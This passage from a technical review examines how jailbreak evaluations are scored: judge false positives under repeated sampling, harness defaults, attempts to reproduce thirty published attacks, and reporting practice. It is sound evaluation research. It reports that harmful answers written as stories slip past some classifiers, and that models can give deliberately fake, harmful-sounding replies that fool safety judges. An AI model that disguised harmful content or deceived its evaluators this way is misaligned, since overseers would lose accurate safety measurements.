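Precision measured in one experiment is also hard to apply to another, because it depends on the true rate of harmful replies as well as on the judge. HarmBench's classifier had a precision of 83.5% on a set in which nearly half the replies were harmful. On a model with a true rate of 2%, the same TPR and FPR would give an ASR of about 18% and a precision of about 11%. Correcting that ASR by multiplying it by 83.5% would give 15%, still more than seven times the true rate.

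The FPR may also differ on the model being tested. Many of the harmless replies in a validation set are borderline, while a well-defended model may mostly give plain refusals, which few judges would flag. The distortion on such a model could therefore be much smaller than in this calculation.

### False positives over many attempts

Best-of-K scoring gives the judge K chances to make a mistake on each request. If all the replies are harmless and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

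1 − (1 − FPR)^K

The chance that a judge wrongly marks at least one reply as a success has the same form as the formula for repeated attempts. With a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.5%, that chance over 100 replies is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. A model that never complied with a harmful request would therefore have a measured attack success rate (ASR) of about 0.5% for one attempt and about 39% for best-of-100.

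Few validation sets are large enough to rule this out. Gao's data contain 326 harmless replies. Even if a judge labelled all of them correctly, its FPR could still be as high as about 0.9%, by the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, about 60% of requests would show a false success within 100 replies. Keeping that share below 5% requires an FPR of about 0.05% or lower, and demonstrating such a rate would take roughly 6,000 harmless replies without an error.

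In practice, a judge may misclassify many replies to one request and none to another. When errors cluster this way, fewer requests have a false success than the formula predicts, as with real successes.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) checked whether false positives explained its high best-of-50 scores. Two people graded 400 replies that StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge had flagged. The judge's precision was 59% for replies generated by greedy decoding and 54% for the best-of-K cases most vulnerable to false positives, where it had flagged only one of a request's replies.

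Those precisions are poor, but correcting for them hardly lowered the best-of-50 scores. For GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, the best-of-50 score fell from 65% to 62%, while the one-shot score fell from 32% to 25%. Most successful requests had several flagged replies, and a request counts if at least one of them is a real success. If each of three flagged replies has a 46% chance of being a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are false alarms is about 10%.

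If the judge tends to repeat the same mistake on a request, three flagged replies are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests. The published one-shot corrections also don't match the stated precision of 59%. Multiplying 32% by 59% gives 19%, not the published 25%, and the corrected one-shot scores as a whole fit a precision of about 79%. One of the two precision figures is probably wrong, but repeated sampling would look effective with either.

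### A Coin Flip for Safety

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) reports that judges in adversarial safety evaluations perform on average only slightly better than a coin toss.

The researchers tested five methods on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests. The methods were direct requests with repeated sampling, GCG, a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide its search, PAIR, and Best-of-N (BoN) with up to 10,000 tries per request. StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge scored all the replies, and people then labelled replies that scored above 0.5.

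The researchers used a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted replies scoring 3 or higher as harmful. They labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired people through a labelling service to label the other 4,272. When they reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions.

They compared these labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They balanced the test data so that half the replies from each model and attack were harmful, which left 2,746 replies and meant that guessing would score 50%. HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to direct requests and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

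A different cut-off would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

These accuracies do not show how judges perform on ordinary output, because the study tested only replies that StrongREJECT's judge had flagged. Suppose a model produces 1,000 replies, of which 800 are obvious refusals that every judge labels correctly. StrongREJECT's judge flags the other 200, and half of those are harmful. A second judge that does no better than guessing on the 200 would label 100 of them correctly, so its accuracy would be 50% in this study and 90% on all 1,000 replies.

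StrongREJECT's judge had already wrongly flagged the study's harmless replies as harmful, so another judge was more likely to misclassify these than most harmless replies. This may explain much of why HarmBench's classifier scored so far below the 90% accuracy Gao measured, although the models, attacks and labelling rules also differed. The study cannot show how much harm StrongREJECT's judge missed, because nobody labelled the replies it passed as safe.

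The researchers used the filter because most attempts fail, and labelling thousands of plain refusals would have used up their budget without revealing much. The filter also helps measure how much of a published ASR is real. Every success in the ASR is a flagged reply, so the answer depends on the share of flagged replies that are really harmful.

Unfortunately, the paper contradicts itself about that share. It reports 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The two counts add up to 6,642, the total in the abstract, but 1,437 is 22% of that total, so the percentages appear to be swapped. The paper's description of the ratings supports the counts. It notes that the number of replies falls with each step from 1 to 5, and in that case ratings 1 and 2 must make up at least 40% of the sample, so the harmful share cannot be 78%. (One passage gives the total as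 6,442, but the 2,370 and 4,272 labels add up to 6,642.)

If the counts are correct, only about one flagged reply in five was harmful. This low precision reflects the number of attempts as well as the quality of StrongREJECT's judge, since even a judge that rarely flags harmless replies will produce false alarms when there are enough of them. For example, if BoN samples 10,000 harmless replies to a request and the judge's FPR is 0.1%, ten of them will be flagged. If the judge also flags three harmful replies, its precision is 23%.

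### How far Best-of-N falls

*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that correcting for judge errors can change how attacks rank. In the example the paper highlights, Best-of-N (BoN) had the highest attack success rate (ASR) before correction and the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision. They conclude that some attacks score well because the judge mistakenly counts failed attempts as successes.

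That contrasts with the small corrections in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks*, although the two papers share three researchers and used the same judge to flag replies. One reason is the number of attempts, since 10,000 tries produce far more false alarms than 50. Another is the correction method. Multiplying by precision treats each successful request as if it rested on a single flagged reply, which is right if the evaluator stops at the first one. But if each flagged reply has an independent 22% chance of being real, the chance of at least one real success is 22% with one flagged reply, 71% with five and 92% with ten. Multiplying by precision would therefore lower BoN's success rate too much on requests with many flagged replies. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request, and its calculations for Gemma 3 1B show that a single one from BoN provides very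 little confidence that the attack worked.

The evidence supports the claim that false positives can inflate BoN's score a lot, and more than they inflate some other attacks' scores. It gives weaker support to the claim that BoN is the least effective of the five attacks, because that ranking depends on a correction that ignores repeated successes and missed harms.

### Writing style

A judge's error rates can also change with the way a reply is written. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 human-labelled replies from JailbreakBench's data, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet-point list, a news report and a story. New human labels matched the originals for all the lists and stories and for 99% of the news reports, so the rewriting had left the harm almost unchanged.

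The judges had the most trouble with stories. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies each judge missed, the percentage of harmless replies it wrongly flagged as harmful, and the resulting ASR. The correct ASR is 50% in every case.

| Judge | Missed, original → story | False alarms, original → story | ASR, original → story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 → 36 | 22 → 14 | 55 → 39 |
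| ShieldGemma | 50 → 70 | 10 → 4 | 30 → 17 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 → 2 | 12 → 18 | 54 → 58 |
| WildGuard | 2 → 12 | 12 → 6 | 55 → 47 |

With HarmBench's classifier, a model that told its harmful answers as stories would look 16 percentage points safer than one that gave the same information plainly. With Llama Guard 3, it would look slightly less safe. The rates of missed harm and false alarms are each based on 50 replies, so one reply changes a rate by two percentage points. The changes for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard involve at most five replies each and could be noise. The other two judges missed harm in 12 and 10 more replies, which is harder to dismiss as noise.

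Bullet points made all four judges very slightly more accurate, but the news style raised the share of harmful replies that HarmBench's classifier missed, from 12% to 24%.

Attacks also affect the style of responses. DeepInception, for instance, asks for a story, so its score may partly depend on how accurately the judge classifies fiction. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a different classifier gave DeepInception no successes, possibly because it classified fiction poorly.

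People can also manipulate judges deliberately. Gao found, as did Eiras and colleagues, that a judge can do well on ordinary replies but fail badly when someone tries to mislead it.

### Replies that only sound harmful

Some false positives come from replies that look like successful jailbreaks but contain nothing useful. In a 2024 paper, *"Not Aligned" is not "Malicious"*, Mei and colleagues describe these replies as hallucinations and report that widely used judges often count them as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks which append nonsense strings to a request may produce more such replies than other attacks, in which case judge errors would inflate their success rates more. The judge that Huang and colleagues used for Generation Exploitation flagged even replies consisting only of special tokens, which the researchers had to filter out.

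Mei and colleagues also found that judge errors can lower the measured ASR. A search for refusal phrases gave one version of the persuasion attack PAP an ASR of zero on every model they tested, while their own judge gave it up to 43%, even on GPT models. Correcting only for empty replies would not have fixed this underestimate.

A model may also produce a false answer on purpose. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov et al., 2025) describes models that respond to harmful requests with deceptive text that sounds harmful and fools safety classifiers. Wu and colleagues used the same kind of deliberately wrong answer to test judges. If one model tends to refuse openly and another to give fake instructions, the second will have a higher ASR with most judges, although neither has helped the attacker.

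Whether that higher ASR is an error depends on the definition of success. Each fake answer is a false positive if success means useful help, but the label is less clear if success means willingness to comply, because a reply that looks compliant may have been the model's way of refusing. Labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* were told to judge intent and compliance, so they could mark a reply as harmful even if its code would not run or its instructions would fail. Had they judged usefulness instead, precision would have been even lower than 22%.

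Judges can be much more accurate on this kind of reply if they have a definition of success to check it against. *JailMeter* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the reply addresses the malicious request and answers it completely. Its judge was 97.27% accurate on 330 difficult, human-labelled replies, with the easy refusals removed. But the same researchers designed the judge and the test, so accuracy may be lower on replies that other people collected and labelled.

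### When judges agree

Evaluators sometimes use several judges, hoping their errors will cancel. This works if the errors are independent. Four judges that are each wrong 20% of the time would then all be wrong on 0.16% of replies. If they all make the same mistakes, the panel is wrong on 20% of replies, the same as a single judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found a good deal of shared error. The researchers measured agreement among the four judges with a score based on entropy:

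agreement = 1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of judges that label the reply harmful. A unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split about 0.19 and an even split 0. On several of the 100 requests, the average score was close to 1 and yet the judges consistently disagreed with the human labels.

Another test measured each judge's accuracy on the replies that all the other judges got wrong. Three judges were right on 51% to 59% of the full set, but on only 17% to 30% of these replies. If the judges' errors were independent, their accuracy would have been the same on both. Judges may share errors because they learned from similar examples or because they react to the same alarming words.

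Because of the filter, every harmless reply in the data had already misled StrongREJECT's judge, so the sample probably contains more shared mistakes than ordinary output does. The results still show that a unanimous panel can be wrong, and they apply to exactly the replies that an evaluator would count as successes.

The researchers also tried keeping only the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, which raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. The paper gives the starting accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. The resulting score is more trustworthy, but the benchmark leaves out the subtler harms that judges cannot yet recognise.

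## Differences between evaluation harnesses

Most evaluators install a harness, name a model and a benchmark, and accept the defaults for everything else. Two evaluators using different harnesses can therefore publish different scores for the same model and the same requests, even if neither makes a mistake.

### The MMLU dispute of 2023

The best-known early case had nothing to do with safety. MMLU is a general-knowledge test with four possible answers to each question, so scoring it takes no judge. In 2023 users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the software. Three programs ran the same questions with slightly different prompts and different scoring rules:

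- The test's original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest.
- HELM, from Stanford, let the model produce any token and marked it wrong unless it was the correct letter.
- The leaderboard's program, lm-evaluation-harness, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together.

LLaMA-65B scored 48.8% on the leaderboard's harness and 63.6% and 63.7% on the other two. Falcon-40B beat it by about 4 points on the leaderboard's harness but trailed it by 7 or 8 on the others. A fixed correction would not have made the scores agree, because some weaker models scored higher on the leaderboard's harness than on the others.

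Volunteers changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face had to rerun every model. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) retested the major models with standard prompts, although Claude needed its own. It published every prompt and prediction and compared the results with the developers' figures.

### Where two safety harnesses differ

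A safety evaluation has more settings than a multiple-choice test, so it has more defaults. Suppose two users send the fake-charity request to the same open model through different harnesses.

The first difference between two harnesses may be the chat template. One harness may read it from the model's repository while the other uses its own, perhaps older, copy. The two versions may differ, for example, in whether they insert today's date.

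Harnesses may also handle batching and padding differently. Each enforces a context length, which limits how many tokens the model can process at once. If this limit is set too low, the harness cuts text from long prompts, which may remove the system prompt, part of the attack or part of the request. Ordinary requests are short enough to fit, so the problem mainly affects attacks with long prompts.

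Nguyen and colleagues ran Llama 2 and Vicuna in the inference engine Ollama with a context length of 2,048 tokens. One of their attacks puts twenty example question-answer pairs before the request. If each pair took 100 tokens, the examples alone would fill 2,000 of the 2,048. A low score for such an attack could mean that the model resisted it or did not receive the whole prompt.

Sampling defaults also vary. Nguyen and colleagues kept Ollama's default temperature of 0.8 for Llama 2 and Vicuna, along with a penalty on recently used tokens, but ran Qwen3 at 0.6 without the penalty. Any comparison of Qwen3's scores with those of the other two models is therefore also a comparison of different sampling settings.

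Each harness also has a default stopping rule and a default judge, and one harness may pass less of the reply to the judge than another does.

### AdversariaLLM and JudgeZoo

*AdversariaLLM*, the jailbreak toolbox whose tokenization and batching tests were described earlier, was built partly to fix these defaults. It uses Hugging Face's model library and reports several recurring faults in the model set-ups there.

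| Problem | What the developers changed |
|---|---|
| Chat templates that differ from the model developer's | Used corrected templates from a public collection where one existed |
| Wrong or missing padding and end-of-turn tokens | Set the tokens by hand for every supported model |
| Inconsistent trimming because of a wrong context length | Corrected long-prompt behaviour by hand |
| Number format and quantization left to a default | Made the user choose both explicitly |
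| Dates and other changing text in templates | Stored every token ID sent to the model |

The paper doesn't measure how much each of these faults changes a score. Its headline gain of up to 28% comes from tokenization fixes for one attack on one Llama 2 model, so it is little help in estimating the effect of other faults, such as a wrong context length. The list is good evidence that the faults exist, but weaker evidence that they have distorted many published results.

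*AdversariaLLM* compares its toolbox with four other frameworks, including garak and HarmBench, and finds that only the toolbox tests for over-refusal. The toolbox also records the computation used to find an attack prompt separately from the computation used to sample replies, because some attacks need a long search and others need thousands of replies.

JudgeZoo, the toolbox's companion package, contains 13 judges from earlier work, including HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's rubric. It also works on its own, since researchers often write their own attack code instead of using existing frameworks. JudgeZoo displays a warning if a user changes something that the original judge fixed, such as the underlying language model. The warning means that the judge is no longer the one its developers validated, but it does not indicate whether the new one is better or worse.

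The developers say that results can still differ slightly between types of hardware. The toolbox mainly supports open-weight models, and it can't yet test defences outside the model. A corrected harness also has its own defaults, so its scores aren't comparable with older ones, just as the leaderboard's scores weren't after the MMLU fix.

### Changing the judges in garak

Garak is an open-source vulnerability scanner that sends a model many prepared attacks and reports an attack success rate (ASR) for each category. Companies use such scanners to decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy. In version 0.13.2, 82% of garak's built-in judges are fixed rules, such as searches for particular strings.

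*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing only the judge. The study ran 25 attack categories on Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, at temperature 0 and with replies of up to 512 tokens. Garak's default judges labelled the replies, and Grok 4.1 labelled the same replies using a general rubric for whether an attack had worked. The study then calculated the disagreement rate D, the share of replies that the two judges labelled differently.

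D was above 5% in 22 of the 25 categories and above 50% in six. It ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category.

A high D doesn't necessarily mean a different ASR. If one judge flags ten replies out of 100 and the other flags ten different ones, D is 20% but both report an ASR of 10%. The two scores can differ by at most D:

|ASR₁ − ASR₂| ≤ D

The judge could noticeably affect the score in 22 categories, but not in the other three.

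To find out which judge was more accurate, Erez and colleagues had a third language model, GPT-5.2, label the replies in the 22 categories. The table shows the percentage of labels on which each judge matched GPT-5.2 in selected categories.

| Category | Garak's default | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0 | 93.7 |
| MalwareGen | 20.7 | 95.3 |
| Topic | 51.2 | 59.5 |
| Encoding | 71.7 | 73.7 |
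| TAP | 82.1 | 74.6 |
| Leak Replay | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| All 22 categories | 72.4 | 89.3 |

The 2% match rate for Misleading is too low to be explained by careless judging. Random guessing would match about half the time, and reversing every label from this judge would give 98%. The default rule and the language models probably measured different things, or the rule has success and failure reversed.

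The paper's most quoted figure, that scores can vary by up to 33 points either way, is a calculated margin, not an observed change. For each category, the researchers took the share of replies on which Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed, then added it to and subtracted it from Grok's ASR to get an interval. The interval therefore compares two language models, not garak's defaults with a replacement. It is also a worst case, since it would take every disagreement pushing the score in the same direction to reach either end. The published agreement rates also don't quite match the 33-point figure, since Topic's 59.5% agreement would give a margin of about 40 points.

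The reference labels are the study's main weakness. They come almost entirely from GPT-5.2, and Grok may match it partly because language models with similar instructions make similar mistakes. The paper's first author alone labelled 200 replies as a check and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. That agreement is reassuring overall, but the sample included only about eight or nine replies per category. Four of the 14 disagreements were in Encoding, so the accuracy figures for that category are unreliable.

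The defaults still perform poorly in categories such as MalwareGen, where the gap is far larger than any plausible error in the reference. But the rules did better than language models in four of the 22 categories, so replacing every rule isn't the best option. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% when the researchers replaced 17 judges and kept the other defaults. They chose the order of replacement using the same replies on which they measured accuracy, which slightly inflates that result. A majority vote of Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Phi-4 scored 88.1%, slightly below Grok alone.

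### Rebuilding thirty attacks

If changing one component can move a score this much, matching all of them should make the scores agree. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this. Its system uses one language model to turn a jailbreak paper into a plan, another to write the code, and a third to check the code against the plan. The system rebuilt 30 published attacks, 22 with help from the original code and eight from the paper's text alone.

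For each attack, the researchers picked one result from its paper and matched the dataset, target model, attack settings and, where possible, the judge. In three cases, GPT-4o replaced the original human judges. On average, the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 points higher than the published ones.

Positive and negative differences largely cancel out in that average. The differences range from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it. Of the 30 attacks, 18 came within five points of the published rate, six were between five and ten points away, and six were further off. The paper reports a mean absolute difference of 5.7 points. Three of the differences in its results table don't match the two rates beside them. Correcting these raises the mean absolute difference to 5.9 points and leaves the 0.26 average unchanged.

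Chance may account for much of the spread. Many of the rebuilt rates are even percentages, as they would be if each run used 50 requests. If two independent runs of that size both had a true rate of 80%, the difference between their measured rates would have a standard deviation of 8 points, about the same as that of the 30 gaps. The two runs often used similar requests, so chance probably explains somewhat less of the spread than this calculation suggests.

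The procedure also favours agreement with the published rates. When a rebuilt attack scored more than ten points below its published rate, a more capable coding agent looked for the cause and tried again, and Fang and colleagues kept the new version only if it scored at least as well. Six attacks went through this step, without which the average would have been about 1.5 to 2 points below the published rates. Attacks that scored above their published rates got no such correction, even the one that was 20 points too high. Fang and colleagues attribute that excess partly to stronger retries.

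A reproduced attack can also match the original's percentage while working differently. Fang and colleagues describe some checks for this in slides for a 2026 conference talk. For one attack, all 50 generated prompts had the intended structure. For another, three traced cases had the same outcomes as the original, although one needed two extra rewrites. In a manual review, four attacks scored between 12 and 16 out of 16. These results are encouraging, but the checks cover only a few of the 30 attacks.

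### With and without the original code

Published papers leave out details that the code contains, such as default values, retry rules and the exact layout of prompts. To measure the effect of these omissions, Fang and colleagues rebuilt five of the attacks twice, once with the original code and once without it. The last column below is calculated from the differences they report, and all figures are ASR in per cent.

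| Attack | Published | Rebuilt with code | Rebuilt from text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 87.1 | 96.0 | 90.7 |
| ABJ | 82.1 | 87.0 | 81.8 |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0 | 88.0 | 53.2 |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0 | 64.4 | 54.3 |
| GTA | 100 | 100 | 51.4 |

The paper reports average attack success rates of 86.3% with code and 66.5% without it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. Having the code clearly made the attacks stronger, but not consistently more faithful to the originals. In four of the five cases, the version built from text alone was closer to the published rate. The exception was GTA, which lost almost half its successes without the code.

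The full set of 30 shows a similar pattern. The 22 attacks with code averaged about 2 points above the published rates, and the eight without it averaged about 4.5 points below. The mean absolute gaps were about 6 and 5 points, respectively. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two groups contain different attacks. The researchers also chose the five in the table partly because they had shown large gains. Still, if the aim is to reproduce a measurement, a score higher than the original isn't a successful replication.

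### What the two studies imply about the cause

Two studies suggest that differences in set-up cause much of the divergence between published scores, including very different ASRs for the same model. *Jailbreak Foundry* provides evidence that jailbreak results can be reproduced. When it matched the main settings, most of the attacks came out close to their published rates, even though a language model had rewritten the code. The garak study held the replies fixed and still found large disagreements.

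This evidence is incomplete because half of the 30 published rates were above 90%, and attacks that strong will score near the top under many set-ups. *Jailbreak Foundry* also matched several settings together, so its close average agreement with the published rates can't show which settings matter most. A study that changed one default at a time, across many attacks, would be much more informative.

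One failure may come from harness defaults. The ISA attack stayed 16 points below its published rate after the extra repair step, although its main logic already matched the original code. Fang and colleagues suspect the message format, the default reply length and the way the harness assembles prompts, but they didn't test these explanations. Users rarely look at any of these three settings.

Even within the same harness, a model's safety score can vary widely depending on the attack. Across all 30 attacks, run with one dataset and one judge, the attack success rate against GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94%, with a mean of 29.5%.

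### One model, several published scores

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, received very different safety scores in 2025. Soon after its release, Cisco announced that the model had blocked none of the harmful prompts in its test. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer's paper, reports far lower rates of unsafe replies, and *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a benchmark of jailbreak attacks, reports results in between.

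| Source | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 50 random HarmBench requests, automated jailbreak search | 100% ASR |
| *TeleAI-Safety* | Nine attacks, scored separately | 38–59% ASR |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Developer's safety scenarios, model alone | Over 20% unsafe |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | The same, with a risk-control system | About 10% unsafe |

Much of the gap between the top and bottom rows comes from what each test measured, and one model could easily produce all of these numbers without any change to its weights. Cisco counted a request as a success if its algorithm found any jailbreak for it, so the 100% is a score over many attempts. Cisco ran the target model at temperature 0 and combined automatic refusal detection with human checks. DeepSeek's figures are rates of unsafe replies in its own scenarios. The lower one is for a model with an extra safeguard, which roughly halved the unsafe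 rate and came with a rejection rate of around 25%.

The same distinction complicates comparisons with other models. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found ten times as many unsafe replies from DeepSeek-R1 as from OpenAI's o3-mini, but notes that a policy-violation feature probably blocked many unsafe inputs to o3-mini. The gap may therefore be due as much to this feature as to the models themselves.

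The difference between Cisco and *TeleAI-Safety* is harder to explain, because both used automated attacks. Cisco's post doesn't name its algorithm or give the number of attempts, the system prompt, the reply length or where the model ran. It does relate the algorithm to the team's earlier work on TAP, which scored 50% in *TeleAI-Safety*. That benchmark's results table labels the model only "Deepseek-R1", a name people also use for the smaller models DeepSeek distilled from the original. Without the full settings behind both scores, nobody can tell how much of the 50-point difference came from the attack, the requests, the number of attempts, the judge and possibly the model itself. The judge could account for a good part, since different judges' scores for one attack on Vicuna had a standard deviation of 34 points in *TeleAI-Safety*.

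Results for the TAP attack differ even more on Llama 3.1. TAP scored 14% in *TeleAI-Safety*, while He and colleagues measured 91.5% on the 8B version after 100 calls. The *TeleAI-Safety* results table omits the model size, call budget and judge behind the 14%, all of which are needed to explain the gap.

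## What to record and report so that a score can be reproduced

Differences between published scores are often hard to explain because evaluators did not save the settings that could account for them. Most of those settings are already in the evaluation software during the run, so saving them takes little effort.

### A record for one evaluation

Suppose a team tests an invented open model, Example-8B-Chat, on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. A helper model rewords each request once, and the team samples five replies to each reworded prompt. The attack counts as successful on a request if the judge flags at least one of the five replies.

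| Setting | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Example-8B-Chat, repository revision 4c1e9a, BF16 weights, no quantization |
| Software | vLLM 0.6.3, one A100 processor, batch size 32, harness commit 7d20b8 |
| Requests | All 100 harmful requests, listed by number |
| Attack | The 100 reworded prompts, plus the helper model's version, instructions and settings |
| System prompt | "You are a helpful assistant", with the template's date line fixed at 1 October 2026 |
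| Input tokens | Every token ID for every prompt; each prompt ends with the assistant header and a blank line |
| Prefill | None |
| Decoding | Temperature 0.7, no improbable tokens discarded, seeds 1 to 5 |
| Token limit | 1,024; six of the 500 replies reached it and none were empty |
| Attempts | Five per request, with no early stop |
| Judge | Model name and dated version, StrongREJECT's instructions in full, temperature 0, success above 0.5 |
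| Judge check | People confirmed 41 of 50 flagged replies and found one harmful reply among 50 unflagged ones |
| Harmless requests | The 100 matching harmless requests, unmodified, one reply each; four refused |
| Saved output | All replies, their token IDs and the judge's full answers |
| Result | Best-of-5 ASR 34% (95% interval 25–44%); average one-shot ASR 15% |

The saved files do more work than the descriptions, since a list of token IDs stays the same when somebody updates the default template.

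Larsen published a record of this kind, down to the versions of the inference engine and the processor's software. Larsen lists the chat template only as "model default", which a later reader may not be able to recover. The entry for the Claude judge is more useful because it notes that nobody set a temperature and gives the provider's default, 1.0.

Larsen also states how the software extracted a verdict from the judge's answers. It used the first appearance of "REFUSE", "PARTIAL" or "COMPLY" and excluded answers with none of these words. An answer such as "I would not call this REFUSE, it is COMPLY" would therefore have been counted as a refusal. A rule like that belongs in the record along with the judge's instructions.

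*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the government AI institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, adds that evaluators should label each log with its purpose. Otherwise somebody may later mistake a debugging run for the final test.

### When a replication disagrees

A second team follows the record and gets 52%. If the two scores came from independent samples of 100 requests, chance would produce an 18-point gap about 1% of the time. Both teams used the same requests, so chance is an even less likely explanation.

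The teams should start with the judges, since they can judge saved replies again without rerunning the target model. Each team first reruns its own judge on its own replies. If the score changes, the judge is noisy or its provider has changed it. Then the teams swap replies and judge them. The figures here are best-of-5 attack success rates (ASR) in per cent.

| | First team's judge | Second team's judge |
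|---|---|---|
| First team's replies | 34 | 49 |
| Second team's replies | 37 | 52 |

Changing the judge adds 15 points for either set of replies, while changing the replies adds only 3. The teams can therefore go straight to comparing the judges' versions, instructions and cut-offs. If the top row had been 34 and 35 and the bottom row 51 and 52, the judges would be nearly interchangeable and the difference would come from the replies.

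The swap is a fair comparison because neither team stopped early. If the second team had stopped at the first reply its own judge flagged, a stricter judge would have had no later replies to score, and that judge's score on the set would have been too low.

If the replies differ, the teams can next compare the token sequences for the same request and find the first mismatch. This exposes a missing system prompt, a doubled opening marker or a stray space. If the sequences are identical, the template and the system prompt aren't the cause. A mismatch doesn't prove that it caused the gap in scores, since a small change such as a different date may have no effect. To test whether it did, one team can send the other's exact tokens for a few dozen requests. With a hosted model, outsiders usually can't see the tokens, so they can compare only the messages they sent and any token counts the provider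 returns.

The next thing to compare is reply length. Many replies of exactly 512 tokens point to a length limit, and many empty replies point to a filter or to reasoning that used up the token allowance. Replies that continue into an invented user turn suggest a wrong end-of-turn token. If the two sets of replies have similar lengths, truncation is an unlikely cause, though the wording may still differ.

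The teams then generate new replies from the saved attack prompts, using several new sets of seeds. If the first team's scores range from 30% to 50% and the second's from 35% to 54%, sampling noise could explain the original gap. If the scores stay near 34% and 52%, a systematic difference remains between the two setups, such as the inference engine, number format, padding or host.

Temperature 0 doesn't remove the need for this step on a hosted model. Monteuuis and colleagues sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two Claude models at temperature 0. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

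Rerunning the attack comes last because it can take far more computation than everything before it. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 forward passes for a single request when GCG runs at its default settings, plus 500 of the backward passes that guide the search. Drawing five replies of 500 tokens to all 100 requests takes about 250,000 forward passes. If the teams' scores match on the saved prompts but differ on newly generated ones, the difference arises while the attack builds its prompts. The helper model may have changed, or the attack may use a different rule for deciding that a prompt is good enough.

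The rule an attack uses to accept a prompt can change the score a lot. Monteuuis and colleagues varied how many harmful verdicts in a row the attack required before accepting a prompt. Raising the number from one to ten increased the final attack success rate by 12 to 30 percentage points when the final test also required ten harmful verdicts. Their test set was very small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

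The International Network recommends running a small trial before the full evaluation and comparing the results with the developer's published scores, to catch faults such as a misconfigured chat template. Evaluators should investigate surprisingly close matches as readily as mismatches, because investigating only mismatches will bias their scores towards the published ones.

### How the recommendations compare

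Four papers ask for different additions to a bare percentage.

| Source | What evaluators should add | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | Results from several judges; about 100 replies checked by hand for each new attack or defence | A few hours of reading |
| Chouldechova and colleagues | Judge errors for each target model and attack; a precise definition of success | Many human labels |
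| Larsen | At least three replies per request; a measure of stability | Three times the replies |
| Monteuuis and colleagues | The judge's temperature, the number of verdicts required, and confidence intervals | Almost nothing |

The recommendations mostly complement one another because they address different errors. Using a second judge shows how much the score depends on the choice of judge, and hand-checking can catch mistakes that both judges make. Collecting more replies reduces sampling noise but does not correct a judge's bias.

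The invented record shows how far 100 hand-checked replies can go. The judge flagged 75 of the 500 replies. People confirmed 82% of the flagged sample and found harm in 2% of the unflagged one, so the estimated number of harmful replies is

75 × 0.82 + 425 × 0.02 = 70

That is 14% of the 500, close to the judge's 15%. But one miss in 50 is compatible with a true share of almost 11%, which would mean about 45 missed replies instead of eight or nine. A check of this size will reveal a judge that fails badly on a new attack, but it is too small to settle a difference of a few percentage points.

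Chouldechova and colleagues ask for more because a judge can be accurate on average and still favour one model. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks on eight models, which makes 136 combinations. Labelling 100 replies for each combination would mean 13,600 labels, or about 227 hours at a minute per reply. Spreading 1,700 labels evenly over the combinations would take about 28 hours and give 100 labels per attack and about 212 per model, but it would miss errors specific to one pairing of attack and model.

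Larsen's advice on how many replies to collect per request isn't entirely consistent. In the abstract of the October 2026 revision, Larsen recommends one reply under greedy decoding, three at low temperature and more at higher ones, and says ten are needed when pooling temperatures. In the conclusion, Larsen still recommends at least three in all cases. The evidence for collecting more at higher temperatures is also weaker than it looks. Larsen reports that at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, all five replies are needed to exceed 97% agreement with the majority label, but that label comes from the same five replies, so using all five guarantees agreement.

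Whether three replies are worth the money depends on the purpose. Let pᵢ be the chance that one reply to request i is harmful, m the number of replies per request and n the number of requests. The variance of the average one-shot ASR is then

[variance of the pᵢ + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/m] / n

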